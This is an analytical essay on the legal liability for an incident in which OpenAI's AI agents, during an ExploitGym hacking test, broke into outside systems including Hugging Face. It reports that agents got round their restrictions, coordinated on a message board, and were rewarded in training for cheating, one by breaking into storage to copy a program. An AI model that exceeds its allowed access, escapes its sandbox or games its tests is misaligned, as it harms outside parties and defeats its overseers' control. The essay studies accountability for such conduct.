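- In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in one of its products cut the rate at which agents compromised outside systems to less than 1% of what it had been.
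- No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Extending an existing monitor to a test of hacking ability seems like an obvious step, and the earlier alerts gave OpenAI a reason to take it. The instructions might have defeated part of the purpose of the test, which was to find out what the models could do without restraint. ExploitGym's creators have said that some of its tasks may have no solution, but OpenAI discovered how strongly the impossible tasks were linked to the message board only when it investigated the attack. These figures are good evidence that the precautions would have worked, but not that OpenAI knew this beforehand.

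OpenAI's later reviews found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the research model, and that in one training run the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task. Some of this behaviour had earned reward. One agent, whose task was to recreate a program without seeing it, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI had therefore trained the model, without knowing it at the time, to do the kind of thing the model did in July. OpenAI itself says that reward hacking was a familiar problem, which raises the question of why it ran these reviews only after the intrusion.

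The public evidence strongly supports a finding of negligence and arguably supports one of recklessness. Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI. METR agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its handling of the earlier warnings, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report. The messages staff wrote on 27 June and 7 July would be better evidence of what they foresaw than a report written in August.

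### Whose intention do the hacking laws require?

In the weeks after the attack, lawyers doubted that a prosecution would succeed. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That standard is closer to knowledge than to recklessness in the usual sense, so a prosecutor who had to prove only recklessness would have a better chance than Calo's explanation implies.

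Most of the relevant offences require more than recklessness about the break-in itself, whatever they require about the damage.

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, obtaining information | Intentional | None required |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, damage after unauthorised access | Intentional | Reckless for the more serious offence, none for the lesser one |
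| UK Computer Misuse Act, unauthorised access | Intent to gain access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | None required |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, impairing a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intent or recklessness |
| California's computer crime law, unauthorised access | Knowing | None required |

In 1986, Congress changed the federal act's requirement for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and the Senate committee explained that the access must have been the person's "conscious objective". The committee wanted to spare people who enter someone else's files by mistake. The change now also protects a company whose software accesses systems nobody told it to access. A separate federal offence, sending harmful code, requires intentional damage but not intentional access.

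The UK act leads to a similar result for different reasons. The offender need not have a particular computer in mind, so someone who releases a program to break into whatever it can find is guilty. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to gain access only to the software targeted in the test, which they had permission to attack. Unless they knew that the agents would go further, they lacked the knowledge that the offence requires. The attack would also need a significant link with the United Kingdom.

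The objection to intention-based definitions is strong here. The agents intended the access because it was their means to an end, and many of them knew it was unauthorised. But they cannot commit the offence because they are not legal persons. OpenAI is a legal person, but nobody has shown that any of its staff had the required state of mind.

Legislators could close the gap by making it an offence to run an agent recklessly if the agent then gains access without authority. Such an offence would fit the events of 27 June better than the existing ones do. It would also expose university researchers who test agents in good faith to prosecution, so its reach would depend largely on how courts decided which risks were justified.

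A civil claim avoids part of this difficulty. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told the same reporters that some people favour strict liability when an agent breaks out and does damage, while others would ask whether the company was negligent or the accident was unavoidable. Calo expects it to become harder for companies to defend themselves by arguing that the harm was unforeseeable. He said OpenAI could point out that nothing like this had happened before, but the next company could not make that argument.

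Even a strong case of negligence would face obstacles. The federal act lets victims sue over some violations but excludes claims for negligent software design. Under ordinary negligence law, California's courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, which may include the cost of investigating a break-in. In any case, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action at that time. He had already said he believed OpenAI had acted without malicious intent. If he is right, OpenAI did not intend the harm, but it may still have been careless.

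### The suit under California law

On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, filed a claim in San Francisco under California's anti-hacking law, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he thought it important that "somebody do it" once Hugging Face had declined to sue and Nvidia had agreed to buy the company. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) quotes him and describes the law as a ban on intentional access.

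According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused others to access them, took data and introduced harmful code. The wording about causing access helps LASST, because OpenAI plainly caused it by running the agents. But LASST must still show that OpenAI did so knowingly, as the law requires.

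LASST also relies on AB 316, which stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents, rather than the company, did the hacking. But the law does not prove that OpenAI knew about the hacking. If nobody at OpenAI realised before 20 July that agents were inside Hugging Face, the company can say so without mentioning the agents' autonomy.

To argue that OpenAI did know, LASST could try to attribute the agents' knowledge to the company, as if the agents were employees, but AB 316 does not create such a rule. It could instead rely on the warnings, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the suit does this. The warnings show that staff knew agents were getting around their restrictions. To prove that OpenAI also knew agents would break into another company, LASST needs either further evidence or a court willing to treat awareness of a risk as knowledge. The claim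 would be much easier to make if the California law mentioned recklessness.

It is also unclear whether LASST can sue at all. The computer crime law lets the owners of the affected computers and data sue, and LASST says that, as far as it knows, no autonomous agent has hacked it. It has therefore sued under the state's unfair competition law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports LASST's argument that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023, the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue on a similar basis, provided that it had not spent the resources on the lawsuit itself.

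OpenAI called the attack a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit". LASST is asking for an order that would stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and make the company change its development practices. The order's focus on future conduct may help LASST, because whatever OpenAI knew in early July, it now knows what its agents can do when a test goes wrong. If it repeated the test with the same safeguards, it would have a much harder time denying that it knew the risk.

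### The argument over "rogue" agents

By early November, the incident had also drawn inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the individual attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list these inquiries in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They warn that investigators risk building OpenAI's defence for it if they begin by asking why the models behaved as they did.

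Nguyen and colleagues object to words such as "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned", because these suggest that a machine formed its own intentions. OpenAI, for instance, wrote in its public summary that the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Nguyen and colleagues would describe the same events as ordinary failures of safeguards. OpenAI's managers set the goals and the limits, received the warnings and decided to resume the tests. On this view, it is clearer who is liable than AI companies would like.

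This is correct about where an inquiry into blame should start. Saying "the agents went rogue" doesn't explain why the run continued on 27 June. It can also launder responsibility, in Rubel, Castro and Pham's sense, and if jurors respond as the participants in Kneer and Stuart's experiment did, it may make them more lenient towards the company.

Their chronology wrongly places the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June. METR's count covers 8 to 13 July, after OpenAI had replaced the software store and erased the earlier message board. The staff who let the June run continue had not seen activity on that scale, so the wrong date makes their decision look worse than the evidence supports.

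Nguyen and colleagues also go too far when they deny that a model's outputs reflect any knowledge or intent of its own. We can find that the agents treated the break-in as a means without taking a position on machine minds, and that finding helps the case against OpenAI. The agents were trying to pass, or to help one another pass, a test that OpenAI had set them, using methods that its training had sometimes rewarded. An accident caused by a random fault would be harder to predict and harder to blame on anyone.

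The agents' reasons also help to identify what OpenAI could have done. Investigators could learn that the safeguards failed without studying the models' behaviour, but they would need to study it to learn that agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to test the safeguards, and that the repairs of early July left the agents with the same reason to escape. They could then ask who at OpenAI had the same information, and when. Nguyen and colleagues mention that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If any of those alarms came before 7 July and concerned these tests, they could turn a case of negligence into one of recklessness.
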